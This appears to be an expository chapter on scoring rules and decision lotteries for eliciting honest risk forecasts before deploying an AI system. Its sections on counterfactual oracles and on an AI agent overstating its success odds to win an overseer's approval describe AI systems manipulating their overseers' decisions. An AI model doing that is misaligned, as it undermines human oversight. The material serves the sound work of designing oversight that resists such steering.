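Suppose the office deploys the system only if an expert's risk forecast q₁ is at most 5%. It pays her a fixed fee and deducts $1,000 times the Brier penalty only if it deploys. If she believes the risk is 4% and reports 4%, she expects to lose 0.04 × 0.96 × $1,000 = $38.40. If she reports 6%, the office withholds the system and she keeps the whole fee. She can therefore gain by overstating the risk and blocking a deployment that the office would have wanted.

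Now suppose there is no fee, and the office pays $1,000 times one minus the penalty if it deploys and nothing otherwise. The expert who believes 4% has no reason to misreport. But one who believes 10% earns nothing if she says so, and expects $907.50 if she says 5% and the office deploys. For an office worried about serious incidents, this is the worse of the two errors. The contract that encourages it is also the one a buyer of forecasts would most naturally write, since it pays according to results and pays nothing when there are no results to check.

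Multiplying the score by a larger number doesn't help with either contract, because it raises the reward for steering in proportion.

### A flat payment for withholding

The two contracts differ only in how much the expert receives if the office withholds the system, relative to what she can expect if it deploys. The first contract pays her too much for withholding, and the second pays too little. The office can set the payment in between, so that she is indifferent between deploying and withholding exactly when the office is.

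If the office's threshold is t, an expert who believes the risk is exactly t expects a score of −t(1 − t) when the office deploys and she reports honestly. The office can therefore pay −(Y − q₁)² if it deploys and a flat −t(1 − t) if it doesn't. With t = 5%, the flat payment is −0.05 × 0.95 = −0.0475, or a deduction of $47.50.

If an expert whose belief p is at or below t reports honestly, the office deploys and her expected score is −p(1 − p). Any other report q₁ at or below t lowers her expected score by (p − q₁)², and a report above t gives her −t(1 − t). Since p(1 − p) rises with p up to one half, −p(1 − p) is at least as good as −t(1 − t), so honesty is best.

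If p is above t, honesty gets her −t(1 − t). To bring about deployment she must report t or less, and the least costly such report is t itself. Her expected penalty is then

p(1 − t)² + (1 − p)t² = t(1 − t) + (p − t)(1 − 2t).

The last term is what the lie costs her, and it is positive whenever t is below one half.

| Contract | Believes 4%, reports 4% (deployed) | Believes 4%, reports 6% (withheld) | Believes 10%, reports 10% (withheld) | Believes 10%, reports 5% (deployed) |
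|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty after deployment, nothing otherwise | −$38.40 | $0 | $0 | −$92.50 |
| Positive payment after deployment, nothing otherwise | $961.60 | $0 | $0 | $907.50 |
| Penalty after deployment, −$47.50 otherwise | −$38.40 | −$47.50 | −$47.50 | −$92.50 |

Under the third contract, overstating the risk costs the first expert $9.10, and understating it costs the second expert $45. The office can add a fixed fee to every entry in the last row so that no expert loses money, without changing either comparison.

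The restriction to thresholds below one half follows from Chen and Kash's theorem. They show that a payment rule is proper for a given decision rule only if an honest expert's expected score is a convex function of her beliefs and does not depend on what she reports about actions the office won't take. Here that expected score is −p(1 − p) up to the threshold and constant above it. With a threshold of 5%, it falls and then levels off, which is convex. With a threshold of 70%, it would fall until 50%, rise until 70% and then level off, so it would not be convex. An expert who believed 50% would then expect −0.25 from deployment and −0.21 from withholding, so she would claim 80% to have the system withheld. Few offices would deploy a system with a 50% chance of a serious incident, so the restriction matters little here.

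A more serious limitation is that the contract pays the same for every report above the threshold. An expert who believes the risk is 10% loses nothing by writing 40%. The office learns enough to make the decision, that the expert puts the risk above 5%, but not how far above. The office also has to keep to the threshold it used to set the payment. If it kept the $47.50 deduction but experts knew it would deploy at any risk up to 8%, an expert who believed 6% would expect to lose $56.40 from deployment and would overstate the risk to prevent it.

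### When the threshold depends on her other forecast

A fixed threshold of 5% doesn't reflect what would happen without deployment. Suppose the office cares about added risk, and will deploy if q₁ is no more than one percentage point above q₀, the expert's forecast for the no-deployment branch. If she believes the risk is 10% with deployment and 4% without, and reports 4% for q₀, the threshold for q₁ is still 5%, but it now depends on her own report.

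The office could let the flat payment follow the threshold, with t = q₀ + 0.01. If our expert is honest, the office withholds the system and deducts $47.50. If she claims that the risk without deployment is zero, the threshold falls to 1%, the office still withholds the system, and the deduction falls to $9.90. Her lie makes deployment look worse than she thinks it is, but it doesn't change the decision. The same lie does change the decision for an expert who believes the risk is 4% with or without deployment. Honesty would lead to deployment and an expected loss of $38.40, so she claims that q₀ is zero to reduce her loss to $9.90, which blocks a system that she thinks adds no risk.

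Fixing the deduction at $47.50 creates a different problem. An expert who puts the risk at 4% with deployment and 1% without should advise the office against deployment. But she can raise q₀ to 3%, get the system deployed, and expect to lose $38.40 instead of $47.50. An expert who puts the risk at 10% with deployment and 12% without thinks deployment would reduce the risk, but she would lose $90 on average if it went ahead, so she lowers q₀ to 4% to prevent deployment. Under this contract, both experts use q₀ to steer the decision according to their beliefs about Y(1).

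Changing the payment formula will not fix this. Suppose two experts both believe the risk with deployment is 10%, but one believes the risk without it is 4% and the other 12%. The office wants both to report honestly, so that it withholds the system on the first expert's advice and deploys it on the second's. But experts who differ only about Y(0) rank all reports identically, so both will be honest only if their two honest reports have the same expected pay. All honest reports that lead to withholding must also pay the same amount, c, or experts would choose whichever paid most. Honest reports that lead to deployment must therefore have an expected pay of c too, whether the expert believes the risk with deployment is 10%, 9% or 20%.

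The Brier score can't satisfy that, because its expected value changes with her belief. Only a fixed payment of c can. The expected payment for reporting 10% must be c for an expert who believes 10%, and no more than c for experts who believe slightly less or slightly more. If the payment after an incident differed from the payment after a quiet year, one of those other experts would expect more than c. The two payments must therefore be equal, so the expert gets c whatever she reports and whatever happens. This removes her reason to lie, but also her reason to put effort into the forecast.

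The office can avoid this problem by settling the baseline before it asks the expert. If it takes 4% from another source and announces a threshold of 5%, the flat payment works again. But the baseline is then someone else's estimate, and there is still no payment for getting it right.

### Asking for a recommendation instead

An office that mainly wants a good decision might not need both forecasts. It could ask the expert which option to take and what to expect from it, follow her advice, and pay her according to the outcome. In *Decision Scoring Rules*, Oesterheld and Conitzer work out which payments make her honestly recommend the best option.

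They find that a Brier score for the forecast is a poor choice, for the reason Othman and Sandholm gave. If the best option could lead to several equally likely outcomes and another option is certain to end badly, the expert recommends the certain failure because she can predict it perfectly. Giving or selling her shares in the decision maker's project works. Suppose the outcome is visible in either branch. The office values a year without an incident at 100 points and a year with one at zero, and the system's other benefits are worth 8 points. By the expert's figures, deployment is worth 90 + 8 = 98 points on average and withholding is worth 96.

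Suppose she can buy shares that each pay one cent per point. The first share costs one cent, the second two cents, and so on. If she recommends deployment, she expects each share to pay 98 cents, so she buys until the price reaches 98 cents and expects a profit of $47.53. If she recommends withholding, she stops at 96 cents and expects a profit of $45.60. She therefore recommends the option she thinks is better for the office, and the number of shares she buys shows how good she thinks it is.

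The office knows what the other benefits are worth, so it can work back from 98 points to a deployment risk of 10%. But it learns very little about the risk without deployment. Since the expert preferred deployment, withholding must be worth no more than 98 points to her, so she puts that risk at 2% or more. The office can conclude that deployment adds at most 8 percentage points of risk, while her actual estimate is 6.

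With more than two outcomes, the decision maker also learns less about deployment. If an incident could be minor or severe, the same 98 points could mean frequent minor incidents or rare severe ones. Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that, apart from the recommendation, a proper rule of this kind can strictly reward honesty only about the recommended action's expected value. Paying for anything else about the outcome gives the expert a reason to favour options that are easy to predict.

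In practice the damage may be small. Boeken and colleagues show that a payment based on the decision maker's utility becomes strictly proper if one adds a suitably scaled strictly proper score. Suppose the expert gets $10 per point of value, so recommending deployment earns her an extra $20. A Brier score at $1,000 a point would give her $51.60 for recommending withholding, which would change her advice, while one at $100 a point would give her only $5.16. The smaller score could still change her advice if the two options were within half a point of each other, so no fixed weight works for every possible belief. But the office would lose little by taking the slightly worse of two nearly equal options.

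Chen, Kash and colleagues developed a similar method, which offers a single expert a percentage of the profit in exchange for a recommendation. They prove that a scoring rule exists that will elicit the decision maker's preferred action if and only if a convex function, subject to a technical condition on its slopes, can represent the decision maker's preferences over uncertain outcomes. An office that maximizes expected value qualifies, but one that would rather toss a coin between two options than take either does not. The main advantage over their lottery is that the office can always follow the advice, though it gets no forecast for the options the expert rejected. Chen and colleagues leave open how to share the credit among several experts.

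Oesterheld and Conitzer extend their rules to several experts, with some awkward consequences. No expert may hold a position that pays off when the project goes badly, which rules out the short-selling that helps correct prices in an ordinary market. The office also can't pay an expert extra for evidence that changes its decision. If two pieces of evidence imply the same expected value for the final decision, the expected pay for each must be the same, even if one overturned the plan and the other confirmed what everybody thought.

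None of this works as described when the office can observe only the deployment branch. If it withholds the system and can't see whether an incident followed, it doesn't know whether the year was worth 100 points or zero, so it can't pay out on the shares. It could credit withholding with a fixed value of 96 points, but the expert would then recommend deployment whenever she put the deployment risk below 12%, whatever she thought the risk of withholding was. The threshold would again be fixed, and it would depend on the office's own guess that withholding carries a 4% risk.

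### Experts who care about the decision

So far the expert has cared only about her fee, but many people who know enough to forecast an AI system's effects also stand to gain or lose from its release. Boutilier (2011) studies this kind of conflict in *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts*, using the example of a mayor who asks the local weather forecaster about rain. If the forecaster reports a high enough chance, the mayor will move a ceremony from the park to a private banquet hall, whose owner will give the forecaster a small kickback.

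Suppose the mayor rents the hall if the forecast is at least 30%, the kickback is $50, and the forecaster believes the probability is 25%. Under the Brier payment, raising his forecast to 30% costs him 0.05² × $1,000 = $2.50, so he does it. Boutilier proposes subtracting from the forecaster's pay whatever he gains from the decision. If the mayor deducts $50 whenever she rents the hall, the forecaster's total income is just his score, and he again does best by reporting 25%. Boutilier proves that every proper payment is a proper score minus the expert's own benefit from the decision.

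This relies on the weather being the same wherever the mayor holds the ceremony, and on everyone seeing it. Boutilier notes that the model leaves out the harder case, in which the outcome becomes visible only if the decision maker makes a particular decision. When the event doesn't depend on the decision, even advice that nobody followed can be graded. *Beyond Self-Resolution* (2026) includes a score that does this by valuing a recommendation at what it would have been worth given the outcome. Advice to use the park scores badly after a storm, even if the mayor ignored it. An office can't grade advice about deployment this way, because it never sees the branch it didn't choose.

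Part of the idea still works. If the expert will win a $50 contract when the office deploys, the office can deduct $50 from her payment on deployment and combine this with the flat payment for withholding. This works as long as the threshold is fixed and her gain depends only on the decision. It fails for the hospital insurer who stands to lose $10,000 from a break-in in either branch, because the office never sees a loss in the no-deployment branch and so can't adjust for it.

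The expert also has to agree to take part. If she expects the office to deploy anyway, giving a forecast means taking a deduction she could avoid by staying silent. To ensure that she takes part whatever she expects, the office must leave her at least as well off as she would be under her favourite decision. Boutilier suggests choosing experts whose stakes are small or whose interests already match the decision maker's.

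The office must also know what her stake is. Boutilier shows that if it knows each of her possible gains to within some amount δ, and estimates them all in a consistent way, she can gain at most δ by lying. But the Brier penalty for a small lie is very small. If δ is $10 and the office pays $1,000 per point of Brier score, she might still move her forecast by 10 percentage points, because 0.1² × $1,000 = $10. To limit her to one percentage point, the office would have to pay $100,000 per point of Brier score or know her stake to within ten cents. Our expert's estimate of the added risk is only 6 percentage points, and a consultant who hopes for more work from an AI company has much more than $10 at stake.

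Lovén and Tarkoma (2026), in *The Endogeneity of Miscalibration*, propose moving the approval threshold and leaving the expert's stake unchanged. Their main application is an AI agent that reports how likely its proposed action is to succeed, and gains something if its overseer approves. Suppose the overseer wants to approve actions with at least an 80% chance of success, and approval is worth as much to the agent as 0.01 on the Brier score. An agent that believes 80% but claims 90% worsens its expected score by 0.1² = 0.01, which approval exactly offsets. If the overseer sets the threshold at 90%, agents that believe 80% or more will report at least 90%, and the rest would lose more by exaggerating than they would gain from approval, so the overseer approves the right actions even though some of the reports are false.

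Like Boutilier's deduction, this requires knowing how much the decision is worth to the expert, and it does not elicit honest probabilities near the threshold. Lovén and Tarkoma also penalize the agent for an inaccurate report whether or not the overseer approves. An office that learns the outcome only after deployment cannot impose that penalty on a forecast that led it to withhold the system.

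## Deciding by lottery, and measuring a proxy instead

An expert can steer because her report affects which of her forecasts the office will test. The office can offset this by choosing the branch at random and paying more for forecasts that were unlikely to be tested. The odds may still favour the option the forecasts support. Chen and colleagues calculated how much more the office has to pay. Their result requires two-sided observation, so we assume for now that everyone can see whether an incident follows, whichever branch is chosen.

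### Dividing the score by the odds

Let d be the chance that the office deploys the system after reading the expert's forecasts, q₁ and q₀. Let s be any strictly proper score, written as a payment. The office pays s(Y(1), q₁)/d if it deploys and s(Y(0), q₀)/(1 − d) if it withholds. The expert's expected payment is

d · E[s(Y(1), q₁)]/d + (1 − d) · E[s(Y(0), q₀)]/(1 − d) = E[s(Y(1), q₁)] + E[s(Y(0), q₀)].

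The odds cancel, so on average she earns what she would if both years could happen and the office paid for both forecasts. She therefore gains nothing by changing d.

Take the office that accepts up to 8 percentage points of added risk. When it always followed the forecasts, our expert could earn an extra $51.60 by reporting 13% for deployment instead of 10%, which got the system withheld. Now suppose that 1% of the time the office does the opposite of what the forecasts recommend. If she honestly reports 10% and 4%, the Brier payments are:

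| The draw | Chance | Pay if no incident | Pay if incident |
|---|---|---|---|
| The office deploys | 99% | $1,000.00 | $191.92 |
| The office withholds | 1% | $99,840.00 | $7,840.00 |

The office has multiplied the score for withholding by 100. Averaged over the draw, deployment contributes $910 to her expected pay and withholding contributes $961.60. If she reports 13%, the chance of withholding rises to 99%, but its multiplier falls from 100 to about 1. She then expects $909.10 plus $961.60, so the lie costs her 90 cents.

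Wang and Pfeiffer note in *Securities Based Decision Markets* (2021) that she doesn't need to know the odds, as long as she trusts that every option has some chance of being chosen.

Chen and colleagues prove that a payment rule can make honesty about every branch strictly best if and only if the decision rule has full support, meaning that every branch has a positive chance of being chosen whatever the forecasts are. They also show that, if the payment varies smoothly with the forecast, any such rule must pay in inverse proportion to the chance of the branch. No such rule can therefore avoid large payments when a branch is unlikely, and the worst-case cost grows without bound as the chance shrinks. With a one-in-a-million chance of withholding, a $1,000 payment becomes $1 billion.

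An office with a fixed budget can calculate the smallest chance it can afford to give each branch. Chen and colleagues do this by dividing the largest unscaled payment for the branch by the budget. If the largest payment is $1,000 and the budget is $20,000, each branch needs at least a 5% chance, and the office can give the remaining 90% to the one it prefers. The office could also shrink the payments. At $10 per point of Brier score, with a 1% chance of withholding the system, the largest payment would be $1,000, but an expert who reports a 10% risk as 4% would lose only 3.6 cents on average.

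In a market, the experts bear some of this risk too. Suppose the current forecast for the no-deployment branch is 8% and an expert who believes 4% corrects it. She expects to earn $1.60 on average from the correction, but because the chance of withholding is 1%, she will most likely get nothing. If the office does withhold the system, she receives $480 after a quiet year and owes $7,520 after an incident. Wang and Pfeiffer avoid the debt by selling contracts that traders pay for in advance. A contract that pays $100 if the office withholds the system and an incident follows would cost 4 cents when the forecast is 4%. The buyer will almost always lose the 4 cents, but can't lose more.

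These guarantees apply only to experts who care just about their average pay. An expert who dislikes risk may prefer to steer the decision toward a branch where their pay varies less. In a market, honesty is best only when each forecast is considered by itself, so an expert who trades more than once may mislead the others first and profit from correcting them later.

### Who could commit to the draw

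Chen and colleagues admit that their project manager would have to risk hiring the slower developer, and call this "simply not credible behavior". An office deciding whether to deploy an AI system has a harder commitment to make, because full support requires some chance of each choice. Withholding a useful system 1% of the time loses some revenue and some benefit to users. But the office must also keep a chance of deploying a system that its experts consider far too dangerous. If the experts put the risk of an incident that could kill more than 50 people at 60% with deployment and 4% without, a 1% chance of deploying adds 0.56 percentage points to that risk.

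It is hard to imagine a regulator or a company's lawyers approving that. If the draw selected deployment, the office would have strong reasons to ignore it. Experts who expect this will treat the chance of deployment as zero, so the promised multiplier will have no effect on them.

With a single expert, the office can drop the dangerous half of the lottery if it accepts a less precise answer. Suppose it withholds 1% of the systems it would otherwise deploy, and never deploys one that the expert says adds more than 8 points of risk. Call m = q₀ + 0.08 − q₁ her reported safety margin, which is 0.02 for our expert. The office pays her for q₀ with a Brier score divided by the chance of withholding. If m is positive, it also pays 2mX − m², where X is 0.08 + Y/0.01 if it withholds the system and 0.08 − Y/0.99 if it deploys. By her own beliefs, X averages out to her true margin M, so she expects

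2mM − m² = M² − (M − m)².

If M is positive, she does best by reporting it honestly. If M is negative, claiming a positive margin would lose her money, so she says the system is too dangerous. The office gets an honest q₀ and the right decision, but doesn't learn how far a rejected system exceeds the limit. The method also works when the threshold depends on the expert's own forecast for the no-deployment branch, which no payment could achieve when only deployment produced an outcome. It doesn't work in a market, where experts could again gain by changing whether deployment is possible.

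Even under this weaker lottery, a company could have to shelve a finished product for a year because of a random number. If the product would bring in $1 billion, a 1% chance of shelving it costs $10 million in expectation, which is a lot to pay for a forecast. A regulator with 100 comparable applications might find it easier, since it could reject one otherwise acceptable system at random and budget for one set of large payments.

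### Randomising a staged release

A company that already plans to release a system in stages gives up much less by randomising the order. Suppose it will open the system to 20 regions, and draws lots to decide which 10 get it now and which 10 wait six months. Each region has an even chance of going first, so the multiplier is 2 instead of 100. For each region, experts forecast the chance of a hospital break-in over those six months with and without the system, and the company can score one of the two forecasts. This also works with groups of customers, or with one risky feature of a system that is otherwise available to everyone.

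Deploying the system in some regions can also affect the regions that don't have it. Suppose attackers can reach hospitals anywhere over the internet, and the chance of a break-in in any region would be 4% if nobody had the system and 10% if everybody did. With half of the regions connected, the risk might be 7% everywhere. The company would then see no difference between the two groups, even though full deployment adds 6 percentage points. Honest experts would forecast 7% for the waiting regions because the company will score them on what happens there, but the company wanted to know the risk if nobody had the system, which is 4%.

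Larger units reduce this leakage. A company could randomise by country, for example, but it would have fewer units, and the effects of a cyberattack or an engineered pathogen may still cross borders.

Delayed harms cause a similar failure. If attackers need nine months to learn to use the system well, the harm won't appear in the first six months, and after that both groups have the system. The company could make the second group wait two years, but that brings back the cost and the temptation to abandon the plan. The most serious incidents are also too rare for this kind of test. Usually none of the 20 regions would have one during the trial, so the company would learn mainly about smaller, more frequent events.

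### Scoring only the forecasts nobody reads

Another design leaves the office free to decide whenever it reads the forecast, and rewards the forecaster only when the forecast goes unread. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) proposed this in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* for an oracle, an AI system that only answers questions. They worried that such a system might choose answers for their effect on the reader. In their counterfactual oracle, a random event called an erasure occasionally hides the answer from everyone. An automated system then waits for the outcome and rewards the oracle with a proper score. If there is no erasure, people read the answer and the reward is zero. The oracle therefore does best by reporting E(F | E), the expected value of the quantity F given an erasure E.

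They tested the idea with a small neural network that predicted the profits of 26 fictional companies. If the prediction was public, a company earned 70% of what it would otherwise have earned plus 60% of the predicted figure. A company that would have earned 10 on its own would earn 13 after a public prediction of 10, and a prediction of 17.5 would come true. A forecaster scored on public predictions would therefore have reason to say 17.5. The network learned only from hidden predictions, and its error on those fell to zero. As intended, it kept mispredicting the profits that followed public predictions.

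An office could do the same with a human expert by having her seal her forecasts in envelopes and leaving a few closed for the year. What the office learns depends on what it does when an envelope stays closed. If it always withholds the system then, it can score her forecast for Y(0) but not for Y(1). If it deploys 70% of the time and asks only how likely an incident is, she should answer 8.2%, a mixture of her two forecasts that doesn't help with the decision. Armstrong and O'Rourke make the same point about medicine, where asking whether a treatment works is useful only if someone tries the treatment when the answer stays hidden.

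To get both forecasts, the office could leave 2% of envelopes closed and decide those cases by coin toss. Each forecast then has a 1% chance of being scored. The expert can't change that chance by writing something different, so the office can use an ordinary score multiplied by 100 for both branches and follow the advice whenever it opens an envelope. But it has to deploy 1% of systems at random, even if the unopened envelope contains a warning. If the office can't see the outcome after withholding a system, it also learns nothing about Y(0) from the closed envelopes.

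An office that consults several experts should use one draw for all of them, so that it opens either all of their envelopes or none. Armstrong and O'Rourke warn against asking a second oracle the same question after the first one's answer is erased, because the first would then be predicting a world in which people read the second one's answer. A commenter on *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes* adds that oracles with separate draws would learn from the effects of each other's visible answers.

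*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems (2021)* moves the erasure into the AI system's planning model, so nobody has to hide a real answer. An office could do this with an AI forecaster but not with a human expert. It would have to trust the forecaster's model of what happens when nobody reads the answer.

### Scoring a forecast of something else

The office could avoid random decisions by paying for forecasts of something it will see whatever it decides. Wang and Pfeiffer (2023), in *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets*, consider a company choosing which of two product lines to make. The manager has private evidence about one of them. Experts take turns forecasting this evidence, and she pays them for improving the forecast. She then combines their forecasts with her evidence and picks the product line that looks better. The experts' pay doesn't depend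 on her choice, so they have no reason to steer it.

Wang and Pfeiffer simulated this with three learning programs as experts and evidence that was right two times out of three. After about 5 million rounds, the manager's decisions were as good as those of a statistical model that saw all the evidence directly. A manager without her own evidence could pay an adviser a share of the profit to provide it, or get it from two experts and check their reports against each other. Both versions fail if the adviser or these two experts collude with the forecasters.

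For the AI office, the proxy might be a security drill in which a hired team attacks a copy of a hospital's network. To learn about Y(0), the office must limit the team to the tools that attackers would have if it withheld the system. It could learn about Y(1) from a drill with the new system. The office can run either drill before it decides, so it can score the forecast even if it never sees the real outcome.

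As with the rise in hospital outages, the office can work back from the forecast to p₀, the chance of a break-in without deployment, if it knows how closely the drill tracks break-ins. Suppose the drill succeeds 70% of the time in years when a break-in would happen without deployment, and 20% of the time in other years. An expert who believes p₀ is 4% should forecast 22%, and one who believes it is 30% should forecast 35%. To recover p₀, the office subtracts 20 percentage points from the forecast and doubles the result. If the first expert pretends to believe 30%, she loses $16.90 on average. She would lose $67.60 if the office could score the break-in itself, so the office has to pay four times as much per point to give her the same incentive.

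Paying more doesn't help if the office has the wrong figures for the drill. Suppose the drill actually succeeds 25% of the time in years without a break-in, and the expert knows this and believes p₀ is 4%. She honestly forecasts 26.8%, which the office, still assuming 20%, converts into 13.6%. A 5-percentage-point error in the drill's success rate has more than tripled the estimated risk without deployment. If the office made no such error about Y(1), it would conclude that deployment lowers the risk from 13.6% to 10%, when the expert thinks deployment raises it from 4%.

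To get the right figures, the office could compare drills with break-ins from years before systems like this one existed, but attackers and their tools have changed since then. The office would have to assume how drills relate to break-ins in the year in question, and if only deployment produces an outcome, no later outcome will test that assumption.

The expert must also have no way to predict the proxy except through her beliefs about the true outcome. Wang and Pfeiffer assume that her evidence and the manager's are independent given the true outcome. An expert who knows that the drill team is unusually skilled will forecast a higher chance of success, and the office will mistake this for a belief that hospitals are at greater risk.

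### Lotteries in practice

Researchers have run decision lotteries mainly to choose which scientific studies to repeat, where a random choice wastes some money at worst. *Replication Markets* (Liu, Gordon and colleagues, 2020) describes a project of that name within SCORE, a program funded by the US defence research agency DARPA. Participants traded on whether about 3,000 claims from social and behavioural science would replicate, meaning that a new study would find a significant effect in the same direction. The program planned only about 250 tests, roughly 100 with new data and 150 with existing data. Traders who could guess which claims would be tested might have ignored the others.

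The design dealt with this by giving every claim some chance of being tested and dividing the payoff by that chance. With a flat 5% chance, the simplest rule that Liu and colleagues mention, a correct bet pays 20 times as much if the test takes place. In the first round, 218 people made 1,729 trades on 300 claims. The results would take a year or more, so the organisers also gave monthly prizes based on a score that didn't depend on the results. *Estimating credibility of science claims* (Gordon, 2021) reported that the COVID-19 pandemic had delayed the replications until 2022. An office that asks about a year-long outcome would probably have the same difficulty keeping its experts interested.

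The Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026) reports that 49% of the 164 papers the program tried to replicate did replicate. Forecasts from Replication Markets were right 78% of the time by their best measure, and those from a separate project based on group discussion were right 76% of the time. This is good evidence that people will make useful forecasts about questions that will probably never be settled. It is weaker evidence about steering, because SCORE chose its replications by stratified random sampling, so traders couldn't affect the choice by moving prices.

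Prices did affect the choice in a smaller project. In *Examining the replicability of online experiments selected by a decision market*, Holzmeister, Johannesson and colleagues gave 162 social scientists $50 each to trade on 41 studies. They promised to repeat the 12 studies with the highest final prices, the 12 with the lowest, and 2 drawn at random from the 17 in between. Each study in the middle group had a 2 in 17 chance of being repeated, so they multiplied its payoffs by 8.5. Of the top 12, 83% replicated, compared with 33% of the bottom 12. The market's average error was 35 percentage points, against 42 for a simple survey of the same people, but the two did about equally well on the Brier score. Holzmeister and colleagues suggest a survey may be good enough, since it costs less to run.

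They did not run a second market without the random draw, so their results can't show how much steering the lottery prevented. Wang and Pfeiffer (2022), in *Decision Market Based Learning For Multi-agent Contextual Bandit Problems*, made that comparison with simulated traders. With a lottery and inverse-probability payments, the traders quickly learned to report accurately. When the decision maker always took the option with the best forecast, the traders learned to manipulate the decision, although the decisions were often surprisingly good.

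### When the experts have read the same evaluation

A lottery keeps experts honest even if they all rely on the same evidence. The office scores each expert's forecast against what happens, so she gains nothing by matching or avoiding her colleagues' forecasts. But honest experts can still share a mistake. If five of them have read the same flawed evaluation, they can all honestly report a 4% risk for the no-deployment branch when the risk is really 12%.

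Outcomes will correct the mistake only slowly. With a 1% chance of withholding, the office would need about 10,000 comparable decisions to observe 100 years without deployment. Those years would have 12 incidents on average, where the experts had predicted 4. In any single decision, the chance that the office withholds the system and then sees an incident is 0.12%. Multiplying the payment by 100 preserves the experts' incentives but gives the office no more data.

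*Replication Markets in the Social and Behavioural Sciences* pooled 103 replications from four earlier projects and found a shared error in scientists' beliefs, which were on average about 10 percentage points above the actual replication rate. The researchers could measure this optimism because they had the replication results to compare those beliefs with.

A market at least avoids paying five times for the same evidence. The first expert to move the forecast to 4% is paid for the improvement, and the other four have nothing to add. If one of them then discovers the flaw in the evaluation, she can raise the forecast to 12% and expect to earn $6.40 at the usual rate of $1,000 per point. The office would have to pay much more than that to make a serious search for flaws worth her time.

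With a proxy, shared evidence can undermine honesty as well as accuracy. Suppose the drill team works from a published list of hospital weaknesses that all the experts have read. One expert knows of a serious weakness that isn't on it. This weakness raises her estimate of p₀, but the team won't exploit it, so her best forecast for the drill stays the same. If she raised that forecast to warn the office, she would expect to lose money.

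## When a conditional forecast is not a forecast of the effect

Conditional scoring can mislead the office even if every expert is honest and none can influence the decision. The office scores an expert's deployment forecast only in the cases where it deploys, so she does best by forecasting the risk in those cases. If the office chooses those cases using information she doesn't have, they may be safer or more dangerous than average, and she will adjust her forecast to allow for that.

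The office wants a causal forecast, P(Y(1) = 1), also written P(Y = 1 | do(D = 1)). This is the chance of an incident if someone imposed deployment regardless of the reasons for or against it. Conditional scoring rewards a conditional forecast, P(Y = 1 | D = 1), which is the chance of an incident given the news that the office has deployed. The selection gap is the conditional forecast minus the causal one.

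### A private safety test

Suppose the system is either dangerous or safe, and the expert thinks there is a 20% chance that it is dangerous. If it is dangerous, deploying it carries a 40% risk of a serious incident; if it is safe, the risk is 2.5%. Her causal forecast is 0.2 × 40% + 0.8 × 2.5% = 10%, the same figure as before.

Before deciding, the office runs a private test that flags 80% of dangerous systems and 10% of safe ones. It deploys the system if the test doesn't flag it. The expert knows all this, but she must report before she sees the result.

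| | No flag (office deploys) | Flag (office withholds) |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a dangerous system with this result | 4% | 16% |
| Chance of a safe system with this result | 72% | 8% |
| Total chance of this result | 76% | 24% |
| Share of these systems that are dangerous | 5.3% | 66.7% |
| Risk of an incident if deployed | 4.5% | 27.5% |

The office will score her deployment forecast only if there was no flag, so her honest conditional forecast is about 4.5%. The selection gap is −5.5 percentage points. She isn't steering the decision, because it depends only on the test. If she reported 10%, she would earn $3.05 less on average under the Brier payment each time the office deployed.

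The size of the gap is the chance of withholding multiplied by the difference in risk between the systems the office deploys and those it withholds: 24% × (4.5% − 27.5%) = −5.5 points. The better an office screens its systems, the larger the gap, and the less its conditional forecasts can be used to learn about the effect of deploying one. With a perfect test, the conditional forecast would be 2.5% and the gap −7.5 points, while a test that flagged systems at random would leave no gap.

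For an office that has run the test and seen no flag, 4.5% is the correct risk, but the figure is easy to misuse. If the office mistakes 4.5% for the risk before testing and lowers it because the test found nothing, it counts the test twice and gets 3.0%. An executive who overrides a flag because the experts forecast only 4.5% is accepting a risk of 27.5%.

Subtracting one branch's forecast from the other's can also mislead. If the risk without deployment is 4% whatever the test shows, the difference suggests that deployment adds half a percentage point, when the expert thinks imposing it would add 6. The comparison could even make deployment look beneficial. A dangerous system may be a sign that rivals can build one too. Suppose, then, that the risk without deployment is 12% if the system is dangerous and 2% if it is safe, which still averages 4%. The office withholds only after a flag,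 when the system is probably dangerous, so the conditional forecast for withholding is 8.7%. An office that can observe the outcome in both branches would then get honest, accurate forecasts of 4.5% with deployment and 8.7% without, and could conclude that deployment prevents incidents.

The gap disappears if the office shows the experts its test result before they report. If there was no flag, the expert's causal forecast is now 4.5%. She learns nothing new from the decision to deploy, so her conditional forecast is also 4.5%. If there was a flag, her causal forecast is 27.5%, but the office will never score it because it withholds every flagged system. More generally, there is no gap if the experts learn nothing new about the outcome from the decision.

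### Correcting for what the office knows

A conditional forecast can differ from a forecast of the effect even when the experts know everything the decision maker knows today. *Prediction Markets are Confounded*, a 2015 post by Anders_H, gives an example in which traders who all have the same information estimate the risk of a nuclear attack on the United States if Hillary Clinton or Jeb Bush becomes president. There are seven equally likely ways the world could go, and in two of them an attack happens whoever wins. The causal risk is therefore 2/7 for both candidates. But Clinton wins in three of the seven, one of which has an attack, and Bush wins in the other four, one of which has an attack. The conditional risks are therefore 1/3 for Clinton and 1/4 for Bush, so voters who follow the market will choose Bush even though electing him doesn't reduce the risk.

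The gap arises because North Korea's leader may fall from power before the election, which would affect both who wins and whether an attack happens. Anders_H considers correcting for this with separate forecasts for each case. The leader has a 4/7 chance of staying in power, and the risk of an attack is then 1/2 under either candidate. If he falls, the risk is zero, so the overall risk is 4/7 × 1/2 = 2/7 for both candidates. However, the number of forecasts grows exponentially with the number of such factors. Ten yes-or-no factors would require 1,024 forecasts for each candidate, and people may disagree about which factors to include.

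The office has only one factor to correct for, its test result, but the correction still fails because it requires a forecast of the risk from deploying a flagged system. The office never deploys flagged systems, so no outcome can test that forecast. In the election example, either candidate could win whether or not the leader fell, so each forecast could be tested.

Scott Alexander suggests a simpler correction in *Mantic Monday* (2026). Traders would bet now on what the conditional forecasts will be on the eve of the decision, when most of the relevant facts should be public. In Alexander's example, one party's policies would raise economic growth by 3 percentage points more than the other party's, but a possible oil discovery would both raise growth and help the other party win. Ordinary conditional markets show a difference of only 1.44 points. On election eve, everyone will know whether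 there is oil, and the difference will be 3 points either way, so traders betting now on those later prices should also arrive at 3.

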